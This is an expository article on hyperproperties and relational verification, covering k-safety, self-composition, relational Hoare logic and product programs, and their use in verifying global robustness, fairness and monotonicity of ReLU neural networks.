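# Hyperproperties and relational verification of neural networks

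## Properties of several runs and how networks are verified

A hyperproperty is a requirement that relates several runs of a program or neural network, each on one input. Relational verification means proving mathematically that a system meets such a requirement. Typical requirements for neural networks are that nearly equal inputs always produce nearly equal outputs, that a secret part of the input never affects the output, and that no single disturbance can make an image classifier misclassify a whole batch of images. The idea comes from computer security, where Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term in 2008, and researchers have since applied it to neural networks.

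Researchers try to prove that neural networks meet partial requirements like these because, as Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a proof that a network does its whole task correctly is unrealistic. Nobody can define mathematically, for example, what it means to recognise a cat in an image. Most of the proofs so far concern a single execution.

### Why one execution is sometimes not enough

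Consider a network N that maps one number to another and whose output must stay below 5. If N(0.3) = 7, this single execution is enough to prove that N violates the requirement.

Suppose again that N(0.3) = 7, but the requirement is now that inputs at most 0.1 apart get outputs at most 1 apart. This execution doesn't refute the requirement, because a network that returns 7 for every input has the same execution and meets it. The same argument works for any input and output, so no single execution can refute the requirement. But if N(0.35) = 2 as well, the requirement fails, because the inputs are 0.05 apart and the outputs are 5 apart. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) make this point about classifiers, for which only a pair of close inputs with different classes forms a counterexample.

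Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, defined the distinction in general terms. They model an execution as a trace, a sequence of states, and a system as the set T of all its traces. An ordinary property is a set P of traces, and a system has the property when every trace in T belongs to P. A hyperproperty is a set H of sets of traces, and a system has it when T itself is a member of H. The extra level of sets makes it possible to compare traces. One of their examples is a service contract that requires a mean response time under one second. If the requirement applies to the mean within each execution, it is an ordinary property, because each execution can be checked separately. If it applies to the mean over all executions, it is a hyperproperty, because enough fast executions can offset a slow one. Every ordinary property P also has an equivalent hyperproperty, the set of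 all subsets of P, but the interesting cases are those that need more than one execution.

No finite collection of slow executions can permanently refute the response-time contract, because later quick ones might still bring the mean down. A violation of a safety property, by contrast, shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Clarkson and Schneider extend this notion from single traces to finite sets of traces. They define a k-safety property as a hyperproperty for which any violation can be demonstrated with at most k finite traces. Ordinary safety is then 1-safety, and the closeness requirement above is 2-safety. For larger k, they describe a system that splits a secret into k shares and can output one share per execution. The requirement that its executions never collectively reveal all k shares is k-safety.

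The number k matters for verification because Clarkson and Schneider proved that a k-safety property of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side (self-composition). The theorem does not cover some requirements, such as the secret-sharing rule when it must hold for every k at once. Any violation of that requirement can be shown with finitely many traces, but no fixed number of traces is enough for every violation.

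### The general form for neural networks

A neural network is easier to describe than most programs, because its input determines everything that happens in an execution. As Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, note, a statement about all executions therefore amounts to a statement about all inputs. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, write the relational properties of a network N in this form:

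for all x₁, …, xₖ: if Φ(x₁, …, xₖ) then Ψ(N(x₁), …, N(xₖ)).

Here Φ is a condition that links the k inputs, and Ψ is a condition on the k outputs. A violation consists of k inputs that satisfy Φ and whose outputs break Ψ, so every property of this form is a k-safety property. Boetius and Leue also allow Ψ to depend on the inputs. They need this for Lipschitz continuity, which requires that the outputs differ by at most a constant K times the distance between the inputs.

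The instance that recurs most often in this literature is global robustness. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, define it for a box Ω of inputs (all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, say), a distance ε and a tolerance δ:

for all x, x′ in Ω: if ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε then |N_ℓ(x) − N_ℓ(x′)| ≤ δ.

The expression ‖x − x′‖∞ stands for the largest difference in any single coordinate, and N_ℓ is the output under study. Other requirements fit the same mould:

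| Requirement | k | Φ, the link between inputs | Ψ, the condition on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global robustness | 2 | both inputs lie in the domain, at most ε apart | the outputs differ by at most δ |
| Noninterference | 2 | the inputs agree on everything except the secret part | the outputs are equal |
| No universal perturbation | number of images | each input is a known image plus one shared small change | N classifies at least one image correctly |
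| Monotonicity | 2 | one chosen feature is larger, the rest are equal | the output does not fall |
| Individual fairness | 2 | two people differ in a sensitive attribute and are otherwise alike | both get the same decision |

If Ψ for global robustness requires close inputs always to receive the same class, the network must give one answer to all inputs, as Boetius and Leue conclude. Steps shorter than ε connect any two inputs in the box, and no step may change the class. A tolerance δ on the scores avoids this problem, as does an extra class that stands for "not robust here". Athavale and colleagues restrict the requirement to pairs in which the network is confident about at least one input, because they hold that a good classifier should be unsure near the border between two classes.

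Local robustness, the property that most network verifiers target, looks similar but is an ordinary safety property. It requires that every input x within distance ε of one known input x₀, such as a photograph from a test set, receives the same class as x₀. One can compute the class of x₀ beforehand, so a single execution that gives an x within that distance a different class refutes the property. A proof of local robustness gives no guarantee for inputs far from x₀.

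Until 2026, the standard format for questions to network verifiers, VNN-LIB, assumed one network with one input and one output. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that users who needed to apply a network several times in one question had to merge the copies into one large network file, which prevented solvers from sharing bounds between copies. The new version can state such questions directly. The yearly competition of network verifiers adopted it at once. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list a new monotonicity benchmark for aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which supplied 50 of the competition's 3,618 problems.

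### ReLU networks, soundness and completeness

The methods in this field mostly address feed-forward networks with ReLU activations. Such a network is a chain of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A whole layer with input x, weight matrix W and constants b computes z = Wx + b and then applies ReLU to each coordinate of z. The last layer usually omits the ReLU.

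The ReLUs make verification difficult. If the sign of each ReLU's input is known, the network reduces to a single linear formula. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, and deciding exactly which outputs are reachable is NP-complete (*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, 2026).

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false statement, and complete if it eventually decides every statement with either a proof or a real counterexample. Many useful tools are sound but incomplete, so when one fails to find a proof, the property may still hold. The difference is smaller in practice, because a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some questions open, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) observe in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Soundness is the most important guarantee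 for users. The competition rules that Ladner and colleagues describe award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one.

Even a sound verifier usually proves properties of an idealised network that computes with real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues concede that for inputs very close to the border of a property, whether a counterexample counts as valid can depend on the software that runs the network.

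### The exact encoding of a ReLU

One way to get a complete verifier is to hand the network to a solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimises a linear goal under linear constraints and lets some variables take only whole-number values. Weighted sums are already linear. For a neuron y = ReLU(x), suppose one knows bounds l ≤ x ≤ u. If l ≥ 0, then y = x throughout; if u ≤ 0, then y = 0. Such a neuron is stable and needs no special treatment. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and Tjeng and colleagues describe it with one binary variable a:

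y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

The constraints force y = 0 and x ≤ 0 when a = 0, and y = x and x ≥ 0 when a = 1, so they describe the ReLU exactly. This is usually called the big-M encoding, after the large constant M that simpler versions use in place of l and u.

On the input range [−1, 1], the last two inequalities become y ≤ a and y ≤ x + 1 − a. If x = −0.5, setting a = 1 gives y ≤ −0.5, which contradicts y ≥ 0, so a = 0 and y = 0. If x = 0.5, setting a = 0 gives y ≤ 0, which contradicts y ≥ 0.5, so a = 1 and y = 0.5.

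With this encoding, Tjeng and colleagues handled networks of more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one classifier of handwritten digits, they determined for every test image whether changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could make the network misclassify it. They found such an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images and proved that none exists for the rest. Good bounds made this possible, because around a fixed image most neurons are stable and need no binary variable. When they instead computed l and u for the whole space of valid images and added the restriction to the small neighbourhood only afterwards, the mean time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, not counting the initial hour spent computing those bounds. This suggests that global properties, which have no small neighbourhood to exploit, will be harder to verify.

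### The triangle relaxation

A relaxation replaces an exact constraint with looser linear ones that still contain every true behaviour. The obvious relaxation of the big-M encoding lets a take any value between 0 and 1. On the range [−1, 1], adding y ≤ a and y ≤ x + 1 − a gives 2y ≤ x + 1, and a has disappeared. For general bounds l < 0 < u the result is

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves that the relaxed big-M constraints yield exactly this triangle, and that it is the smallest convex region containing the graph of the ReLU between l and u.

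For [−1, 1], the upper edge is y = (x + 1)/2. At the ends of the range, the triangle contains only the true values, 0 and 1. At x = 0, it contains every value from 0 to 0.5, although the ReLU returns 0. For a range [l, u], the largest error at x = 0 is −u·l/(u − l), so it shrinks as the range narrows and is 0.05 on [−0.1, 0.1].

The triangle is the best convex description of a neuron only when the neuron's input x is considered alone. In a real network, x is a sum over many earlier neurons, and *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that the relaxed big-M constraints can then be quite poor, which slows down a MILP solver.

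### Bound propagation

Solving a large linear program for every question is slow, and bound propagation avoids it. The method computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on neurons layer by layer. A small example shows how. Let

N(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) for x between −1 and 1.

This function is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and returns to 0 at x = 1. Suppose we want to prove that N(x) ≤ 0.6, which is true.

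The crudest version tracks an interval for each neuron. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so N(x) ≤ 1 − 2·0 = 1. This bound is valid but useless here because it ignores that both neurons depend on the same x.

Better versions keep linear formulas in x. The upper edge of the triangle gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. The other neuron enters with a minus sign, so it needs a lower bound, and any line ReLU(x − 0.5) ≥ α·(x − 0.5) with α between 0 and 1 is valid. Together:

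N(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α·(x − 0.5).

The right-hand side is linear, so its maximum lies at an end of the range. The bound is 3 with α = 1, 1 with α = 0, and 0.75 with α = 1/4, which is the tightest bound any α gives. All of these bounds are sound, because the choice of slope affects only how tight the bound is. A program can therefore tune the slopes by gradient methods, as the widely used algorithm α-CROWN does.

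In a deep network, the same substitution is applied layer by layer, backwards from the output. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for each layer. The verifier computes intervals for the neurons' inputs, replaces each ReLU with a line that bounds it on that neuron's interval, and pushes the resulting linear expression through the weight matrix into the previous layer. At the input layer, only a linear function over a simple region remains, and its minimum has a closed formula. The computation runs well on graphics processors and scales to networks with millions of neurons.

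### Branch and bound

The bound of 0.75 in the example does not prove N(x) ≤ 0.6. The triangle relaxation places the suspected violation at x = 0.5, but the network outputs 0.5 there, so this is a false alarm. Branch and bound removes false alarms by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately.

The proof splits on the sign of x, the input of ReLU(x). If x ≤ 0, both neurons output 0 and N(x) = 0. If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) is exactly x, and the bound becomes N(x) ≤ x − 2α·(x − 0.5), which equals 0.5 for α = 1/2. N(x) is below 0.6 in both cases, which completes the proof.

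Fukuda and colleagues describe the general procedure for one-execution properties. The verifier first bounds the whole problem and stops if the bound proves the property. If the bound is too loose and the suggested counterexample is false, the verifier picks an unstable neuron, creates one subproblem where its input is negative and one where it is positive, and repeats the procedure on both. It stops when it has proved every subproblem or found a real counterexample. The method can be complete because fixing the signs of all unstable neurons' inputs leaves a linear problem that a solver can settle exactly. In the worst case this takes 2ⁿ subproblems for n unstable neurons, so the running time depends heavily on choosing neurons whose split improves the bound the most.

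Bound propagation inside branch and bound is the leading approach today. α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2026 competition, uses this approach, and Ladner and colleagues note that for smaller networks it also uses a MILP encoding with bounds from α-CROWN. Chiu and colleagues observe that branch and bound typically becomes less effective as the allowed perturbation, and with it the input region, grows, because the number of unstable neurons rises quickly and the relaxations get looser. For global robustness, each of the two inputs ranges over the entire domain, and only the distance between them is small.

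## Checking that a program does not leak a secret

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference for multi-user computer systems in 1982, before the term hyperproperty existed. One group of users does not interfere with another if its commands have no effect on what the other group can see. Under their definition, deleting all of the first group's commands from the system's history must not change the second group's outputs.

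For a single program the idea is simpler. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, divide inputs and outputs into secret and public ones and require that the public outputs do not depend on the secret inputs. Take this program P, where h is a secret whole number, n is a public whole number that is at least 0, and y is the public output:

```
y := h
i := n
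while i > 0 do
    y := y + i·i
    i := i − 1
od
y := y − h
```

The program starts from the secret h, adds the squares of the numbers from n down to 1, and then subtracts h. With n = 3 and h = 5, y takes the values 5, 14, 18, 19 and 14. With n = 3 and h = 100, the values are 100, 109, 113, 114 and 14. The result seems not to depend on the secret, and the task is to prove this for all values of n and h.

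Information-flow type systems are a common way to enforce such a policy (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2011). They label variables as secret or public and restrict how data may move between them. A simple type system rejects P because the last line computes the public output from an expression that contains h. To accept P, a verifier has to reason about the variables' values.

### Two copies in sequence

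Program verifiers usually prove Hoare triples. The triple {A} S {B} means that if S starts in a state that satisfies A, and S terminates, then the final state satisfies B. A triple describes one execution at a time, whereas noninterference compares two. Self-composition bridges the gap. One makes a second copy P′ in which every variable has a new name (h′, n′, i′, y′), runs P′ after P, and asks the verifier to prove

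{n = n′} P; P′ {y = y′}.

The triple places no condition on h and h′, so a proof covers every pair of secrets.

This works because the copies share no variables and so cannot affect each other. As *Alignment Completeness for Relational Hoare Logics* (2021) puts it, the terminated executions of the sequence correspond one to one to pairs of terminated executions of the two parts. The same argument covers any number of copies and gives the program version of the theorem by Clarkson and Schneider. Let S₁, …, Sₖ be copies of S with separate variables. Then

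{Φ} S₁; …; Sₖ {Ψ}

holds exactly when any k terminating executions of S whose initial states satisfy Φ have final states that satisfy Ψ. The equivalence is useful in both directions. If the last line of P is missing, for example, the composed program has an execution with n = n′ = 0, h = 0 and h′ = 1 that ends with y = 0 and y′ = 1. This one execution of the composed program contains a violating pair for the original.

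Barthe and his co-authors coined the name self-composition, but Naumann (2020), in *Thirty-seven years of relational Hoare logic*, traces the construction to a little-known 1983 paper by Nissim Francez.

Hoare triples of this kind ignore executions that never terminate. For example, suppose a program loops forever if h > 0 and otherwise outputs n. Any two terminating executions with the same n produce the same output, so the self-composed program passes the check. But an observer who sees whether the program terminates still learns whether h is positive.

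### Why the order of the copies matters

A verifier cannot try out every n, so it needs a loop invariant: a statement that is true when the loop starts and that every iteration preserves. In the sequence P; P′, the first loop is over before the second begins. The verifier therefore has to describe the value of y halfway through, without reference to y′. The second copy will end with y′ = 1² + 2² + … + n², whatever h′ is. The final check y = y′ succeeds only if the halfway description already implies that y is exactly this sum. A weaker description, such as y ≥ n, leaves other values of y possible. The first loop thus needs an invariant like

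6·(y − h) = n(n + 1)(2n + 1) − i(i + 1)(2i + 1) and i ≥ 0.

Both sides of the invariant are 0 at the start, when i = n and y = h. Each iteration adds 6i² to both. At the end i is 0, so y − h equals n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6, the formula for the sum of the first n squares. The second copy needs the same invariant with primed variables.

This completes the first proof that P is noninterferent, but the verifier had to find a formula for sums of squares to show that a secret is irrelevant. Many loops have no such simple formula. D'Osualdo, Farzan and Dreyer (2022) note that a full account of what a program computes is usually much stronger than the relational property requires, and so harder to prove.

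In 2005, Tachio Terauchi and Alex Aiken found that the reduction to two copies in sequence, though correct, was often impractical because the automatic verifiers of the time could not find the facts it requires about the first copy. They brought back the type system, this time to find the parts of a program that do not depend on secrets, so that the two copies can go through those parts together.

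In P, the whole loop can run this way, with one iteration of P matched to one iteration of P′. Now a much simpler invariant is enough:

i = i′ and y − h = y′ − h′.

Because the two counters are equal, both loops add the same number in each iteration and stop at the same time. The value of that number doesn't matter, so the invariant would stay the same if the program added f(i) instead of i·i, for any function f. The sequential proof would need a new formula for every f.

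The choice of which steps in one execution to match with which steps in another is called an alignment.

### Relational Hoare logic

Benton (2004), in *Simple Relational Correctness Proofs for Static Analyses and Program Transformations*, introduced a logic for aligned proofs. His main concern was to prove that compiler optimisations preserve what a program does, but he also used relations between executions to express a form of secure information flow. The logic's statements have the form

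C ~ C′ : Φ ⇒ Ψ.

In *Hoare Logic and Variations* (Kfoury, 2018), the judgment C ~ C′ : Φ ⇒ Ψ means that if C and C′ start in states that satisfy the relation Φ, then either both run forever or both terminate in states that satisfy Ψ. The noninterference of P is written as P ~ P′ : n = n′ ⇒ y = y′.

Two of the logic's rules, together with the rule for joining consecutive steps, are almost enough for the proof. The assignment rule is

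x := E ~ x′ := E′ : Ψ[E/x, E′/x′] ⇒ Ψ,

where Ψ[E/x, E′/x′] is Ψ with E in place of x and E′ in place of x′. It lets one work backwards from what should hold after two assignments to what must hold before them. The loop rule has two premises:

- Φ guarantees that the loop conditions B and B′ are both true or both false.
- One iteration of each loop preserves Φ, that is, C ~ C′ : (Φ and B) ⇒ Φ.

It then allows the conclusion

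while B do C od ~ while B′ do C′ od : Φ ⇒ (Φ and not B).

Applied to P from the last line to the first, the rules give these relations:

| Place in the two copies | What must hold there |
|---|---|
| After the last line | y = y′ |
| After the loops | y − h = y′ − h′ |
| Before each iteration | i = i′ and y − h = y′ − h′ |
| Before the first line | n = n′ |

The third row is the loop invariant Φ. It implies that i > 0 and i′ > 0 have the same truth value, which is the first premise. For the second, the assignment rule turns Φ at the end of the loop body into

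i − 1 = i′ − 1 and (y + i·i) − h = (y′ + i′·i′) − h′

at its beginning, and this follows from Φ. Before the loops, replacing i with n and y with h turns Φ into n = n′ and h − h = h′ − h′. The second equation is always true and the first is the assumption. One last rule, which allows logical consequences like these, completes the second proof.

The proof also rules out a leak through termination, because both loops stop after the same number of iterations. There is no such proof for the program that loops forever if h > 0. The loop rule does not apply to it because its loop conditions, h > 0 and h′ > 0, can differ.

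A similar problem occurs when a program branches on a secret without leaking it, as in "if h > 0 then y := y + 1 else y := 1 + y". The basic rules require both executions to take the same branch. Kfoury points out that they cannot even relate a program to the same program followed by an instruction that does nothing. Larger versions of the logic add one-sided rules, which advance one program without advancing the other. For the branch on h, applying a one-sided rule to each copy gives four cases, and y and y′ both increase by 1 in every case.

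Relational logic makes proofs easier but does not make more statements provable in principle. Francez observed that self-composition already reduces every two-execution property of this kind to ordinary Hoare logic. He ended his 1983 paper by asking for a formal characterisation of when the direct relational method gives simpler proofs. In 2020, Naumann wrote that this problem was still open.

### Product programs

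Most existing verifiers accept programs rather than relational statements. Gilles Barthe, Juan Manuel Crespo and César Kunz showed in 2011 how to express an alignment as an ordinary program, a product program, that simulates both executions. For P it can look like this:

```
y := h;  y′ := h′
i := n;  i′ := n′
assert (i > 0) = (i′ > 0)
while i > 0 do
    y := y + i·i;  y′ := y′ + i′·i′
    i := i − 1;    i′ := i′ − 1
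    assert (i > 0) = (i′ > 0)
od
y := y − h;  y′ := y′ − h′
```

The assertions justify replacing two loops with one, because an assertion would fail if one copy could need more iterations than the other. For the third proof, an ordinary verifier can use the same invariant as before to show that if n = n′ at the start, then y = y′ at the end.

A product program must cover every pair of executions, or it may hide violations. Naumann shows that running both copies in lockstep does not guarantee this, because one execution may finish while the other still has steps to take. He describes a more general product in which three conditions on the current pair of states determine when the left copy moves, when the right copy moves and when both do. One of his examples compares two programs that compute factorials, one of which does useful work only in every second iteration. In lockstep, their counters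 diverge. If the product instead matches each iteration of the faster program with two of the slower one, the counters and partial products agree after each match, and the invariant is again a pair of equalities.

Renaming variables does not always keep the copies separate. Naumann mentions languages in which all data structures share one memory area, and machine code with a fixed set of registers. Using relational rules directly can be easier in such settings.

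### Three or more executions

*Cartesian Hoare Logic for Verifying k-Safety Properties* (Sousa and Dillig, 2016) extended relational reasoning from two executions to any fixed number k. Sousa and Dillig write ‖Φ‖ S ‖Ψ‖, with subscripts for the executions, so the noninterference of P is ‖n₁ = n₂‖ P ‖y₁ = y₂‖. Their main application is to Java comparators, methods that take two objects and return a positive number, a negative number or zero to show which comes first. Sorting relies on three rules about comparators, two of which involve three executions. One of those two requires that if x and y compare as equal, they compare the same way with every third object z.

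Sousa and Dillig found a comparator for poker hands on the programming forum Stack Overflow that breaks this rule. The code has a special case for full houses (three cards of one rank and two of another) that compares only the ranks of the triples, but it also applies this case when only one of the two hands is a full house. The code treats three kings and three twos as equal, since neither hand is a full house, yet it ranks three kings above a full house with three eights and three twos below it. The violation appears only when all three comparisons are considered together. Sousa and Dillig report that programs with this comparator can crash or lose elements from collections.

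Their logic also avoids writing out the whole product program. Suppose a program runs one large block of code if x > 0 and another if not. A product of two copies has four combinations of blocks, and a product of k copies has 2ᵏ. But if Φ implies that x₁ > 0 and x₂ ≤ 0, only one of the four can occur. The logic builds the product during the proof and checks at each branch which cases Φ allows, so the proof skips the other three. Sousa and Dillig's tool DESCARTES automates this for Java programs.

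### Searching for the alignment

Lockstep worked for P because both copies have the same n. *Hyperproperty Verification as CHC Satisfiability* (Itzhaky, Shoham and Vizel, 2023) discusses a program for which lockstep works badly, which adds the squares of all whole numbers from a up to, but not including, b. The claim is that an interval that extends beyond another at both ends gives a larger sum.

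For example, the intervals from 1 to 4 and from 2 to 3 have sums 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 and 4. In lockstep, the first iteration adds 1 to the first sum and 4 to the second, so the larger interval temporarily has the smaller sum. To prove that its sum ends up larger, the verifier needs the exact difference between the sums, which brings back the problem of sequential copies. The better alignment makes the second copy wait until the first also reaches 2, when the sums are 1 and 0. Both copies then add 4, which gives 5 and 4, and the first copy alone adds 9. The first sum is always larger after the first step, and the invariant can use this fact.

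*Property directed self composition* (Shemer et al., 2019) automates the search for such alignments. Its algorithm takes a list of basic statements, such as a₁ < a₂, and looks for an alignment and an invariant that it can build from them with "and", "or" and "not". It either finds such a pair or shows that none can be built from the list. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) treats the same search as a game. In each round, the verifier chooses which copies take a step, and an opponent chooses one of the possible results. A strategy for the verifier that always avoids a violation provides both an alignment and an invariant.

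Itzhaky and colleagues instead use a general-purpose logic solver for the whole search. The obvious formulation has an unknown invariant and three unknown conditions, which determine when copy 1, copy 2 or both take a step. It must require that at least one step is always allowed, because otherwise a solver could appear to prove a false property by choosing an alignment that gets stuck before the violation. But this requirement is an "or" between unknown conditions, which the efficient solvers for constrained Horn clauses, a restricted kind of logical formula, do not accept.

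They solve this by describing failure instead of success. They call a state doomed if it leads to a violation under every valid alignment. Whether a state is doomed depends on all choices of the next step, so the "or" becomes an "and", which the solvers can handle. The property holds if no permitted initial state is doomed. Their tool, HyHorn, was orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools, including those based on the two approaches above.

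### When a suitable execution must exist

All of these requirements rule out bad combinations of k executions. Others require that for every execution of one kind, a suitable execution of another kind exists. Beutner and Finkbeiner describe a program that outputs an arbitrary whole number no smaller than a public input l. How it chooses the number depends on whether the secret h is greater than l, but the same outputs are possible either way. The program violates noninterference because two executions with the same l can have different outputs, yet an observer cannot infer anything about h from an output.

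Generalised noninterference allows such programs. It requires that for any two executions, there is a third with the public inputs and outputs of the first and the secret inputs of the second. No finite set of executions can refute this, because the required third execution may lie outside the set. Generalised noninterference is therefore not a k-safety property for any k, so ordinary self-composition does not apply. The verifier has to show how to construct the third execution.

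Beutner and Finkbeiner extend their game for this purpose. The opponent builds the given executions step by step while the verifier builds its own. If the verifier must make a choice that depends on something the opponent decides only later, it may have no winning strategy even though a suitable execution exists. Alignment can help here too, because the verifier may pause its own execution until the opponent has decided. Their tool HyPA verified an example of this kind within seconds.

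Other researchers have adapted the older methods to properties that combine "for all" with "there exists". *RHLE* presents a relational program logic for these properties. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, use a temporal logic to extend self-composition to a larger class of hyperproperties, which includes the security conditions of this form that they had seen. For neural networks, this combination also raises the worst-case complexity of verification.

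### From loops to layers

Compared with these programs, a feed-forward network is simple. It has no loops, so it always terminates and a verifier needs no loop invariants. Two copies of the same network have identical layers, and each neuron in one copy corresponds to the same neuron in the other. The natural alignment is to go through both copies layer by layer, so the verifier does not have to search for one.

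The arithmetic remains hard. In P, equal counters meant that both copies added the same number, but in global robustness the two inputs are only close, so corresponding neurons have slightly different values. Each layer multiplies these differences by its weights and adds them up, and the verifier has to compute how large the differences can become.

Each ReLU is also a branch on the sign of its input. As with the branch on h, the two copies may take different branches. One pair of corresponding neurons has up to four combinations of signs, so n pairs have up to 4ⁿ, compared with 2ⁿ for a single copy. Keeping the inputs close excludes some of these combinations, but a verifier that receives the two copies as one large network does not automatically identify which neurons correspond.

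## Giving an ordinary verifier two copies of a network

Self-composition of a network N works as it does for programs, by duplicating every neuron and connection and giving the duplicates new names. This gives a larger network that takes a pair of inputs (x, x′) and returns (N(x), N(x′)). Where a layer of N multiplies by a matrix W, the same layer of the larger network multiplies by a matrix with two copies of W on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

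The two copies are connected only through the question put to the verifier. For global robustness, the condition ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε becomes two linear inequalities for each input coordinate i:

xᵢ − x′ᵢ ≤ ε and x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ ε.

The verifier then searches for a violating pair, one with N_ℓ(x) − N_ℓ(x′) > δ. One search is enough, because swapping x and x′ covers the case where the second output is larger. If no such pair exists, the network is globally robust. If the verifier finds one, anybody can confirm it by running the original network on x and x′.

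Roy and colleagues describe how a query in the VNN-LIB 2.0 format can declare a second network "equal-to" the first, so a solver can treat both as having the same weights. Support is still incomplete. Ladner and colleagues report that tools in the 2026 competition fell back on the old format for constructs they didn't recognise.

### The first attempts

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced this two-copy encoding, along with a verifier of the same name. The main test case was ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft that consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. The verifier starts by ignoring the ReLUs and solving only the linear constraints. It then repairs the ReLUs that have wrong values and splits a ReLU into its two cases only if repeated repairs fail. It also computes bounds on the neurons, and after it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, these bounds often determined which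 case each of the others was in.

*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that Reluplex could verify global robustness only for networks with a few dozen neurons, compared with several hundred for local robustness. Katz and colleagues attributed this to the doubled number of ReLUs and to the large input domain, which leaves more ReLUs unstable.

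As a compromise for the time being, they recommended comparing every nearby input with one fixed input x₀, but limiting the change in the scores instead of requiring the same class. The scores for x₀ are known constants, so one copy of the network is enough. Katz and colleagues checked this property for one ACAS Xu network at five points, with three tolerances each. They proved it in 12 of the 15 cases and found violations in the other three. On a single machine, the fastest check took 5 seconds and the slowest more than ten hours.

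### Extra layers that produce the inputs and score the outputs

Many verifiers accept only a box as the input region, with a fixed lower and upper limit for each coordinate. The pairs of inputs that are at most ε apart do not form a box, because the limits for x′ depend on x. Boetius and Leue solve this by attaching small networks to both ends of the copies. They construct these networks by hand, rather than training them, so that they express the requirement exactly.

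For global robustness, the first added network takes an input x from the domain Ω and a vector τ of changes, each between −ε and ε. Together, these values form a box. The network outputs x and x + τ, after moving any coordinate of x + τ that lies outside Ω to the nearest limit. If Ω is [0, 1], for example, x = 0.95 and τ = 0.1 produce the pair (0.95, 1). The network produces only allowed pairs, and it can produce any allowed pair (x, x′) from τ = x′ − x.

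Each input of the pair goes through its own copy of N. The second added network then computes the score

s = δ − maxⱼ |Nⱼ(x) − Nⱼ(x′)|,

which is at least 0 exactly when no output changes by more than δ. Ordinary network layers can do all of this, because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b) and |a| = max(a, −a).

The whole construction is a single network with a box of inputs and one output. Boetius and Leue prove that its output is never negative if and only if N has the original hyperproperty. A verifier for ordinary properties can therefore check the hyperproperty without special support for comparing two executions.

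The same method covers a wide range of requirements. The scoring network can express "and" with a minimum and "or" with a maximum, since min(a, b) ≥ 0 means both numbers are at least 0 and max(a, b) ≥ 0 means at least one is. It can also receive the inputs, which Lipschitz continuity requires. For fairness with respect to an attribute with A possible values, the first network takes one person's data, makes a version with each value, and feeds each version to its own copy of N. Boetius and Leue consider this notion of fairness too simple for real use, because a network that never receives the attribute satisfies it trivially.

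For monotonicity, their first network sorts the two values of the chosen feature and sends the smaller one to the first copy. As printed, this construction lets all other features differ between the two inputs, so the verifier checks a much stronger property than monotonicity. Sending both copies the same values for the other features corrects this.

Boetius and Leue did not run experiments, but they name α,β-CROWN as a promising verifier because it accepts networks with branching connections. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) presents a tool that also translates questions about several networks into a form that existing verifiers accept, but when its developers used it to compare the outputs of two networks, every verifier they tried ran out of time.

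### Requiring agreement only when the network is confident

Athavale and colleagues used the two-copy encoding in 2024 to verify classifiers. A classifier cannot always give close inputs the same class, because inputs on either side of a border between classes can be arbitrarily close. For example, if a classifier with one input x gives class A the score x and class B the score 0, the border is at x = 0.

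Their solution uses the network's confidence. Classifiers usually turn their scores z₁, …, zₙ into numbers that add up to 1 with the softmax function:

softmax(z)ᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)).

The confidence conf(x) is the largest of these numbers. In the example, it is 0.50025 for x = 0.001 and rises with the distance from the border. Athavale and colleagues call a network globally 2-safe for confidence κ and tolerance ε if

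for all x, x′: if cond(x, x′, ε) and conf(x) > κ, then class(x) = class(x′).

For robustness, cond means that each numerical feature differs by at most its tolerance. For fairness, it means that the sensitive attributes differ and the other features are within their tolerances.

With κ = 0.75, the example classifier is confident when x is more than ln 3 ≈ 1.10 away from 0. A confident input must therefore move by more than ln 3 to change class, so the classifier is 2-safe for ε = 1.

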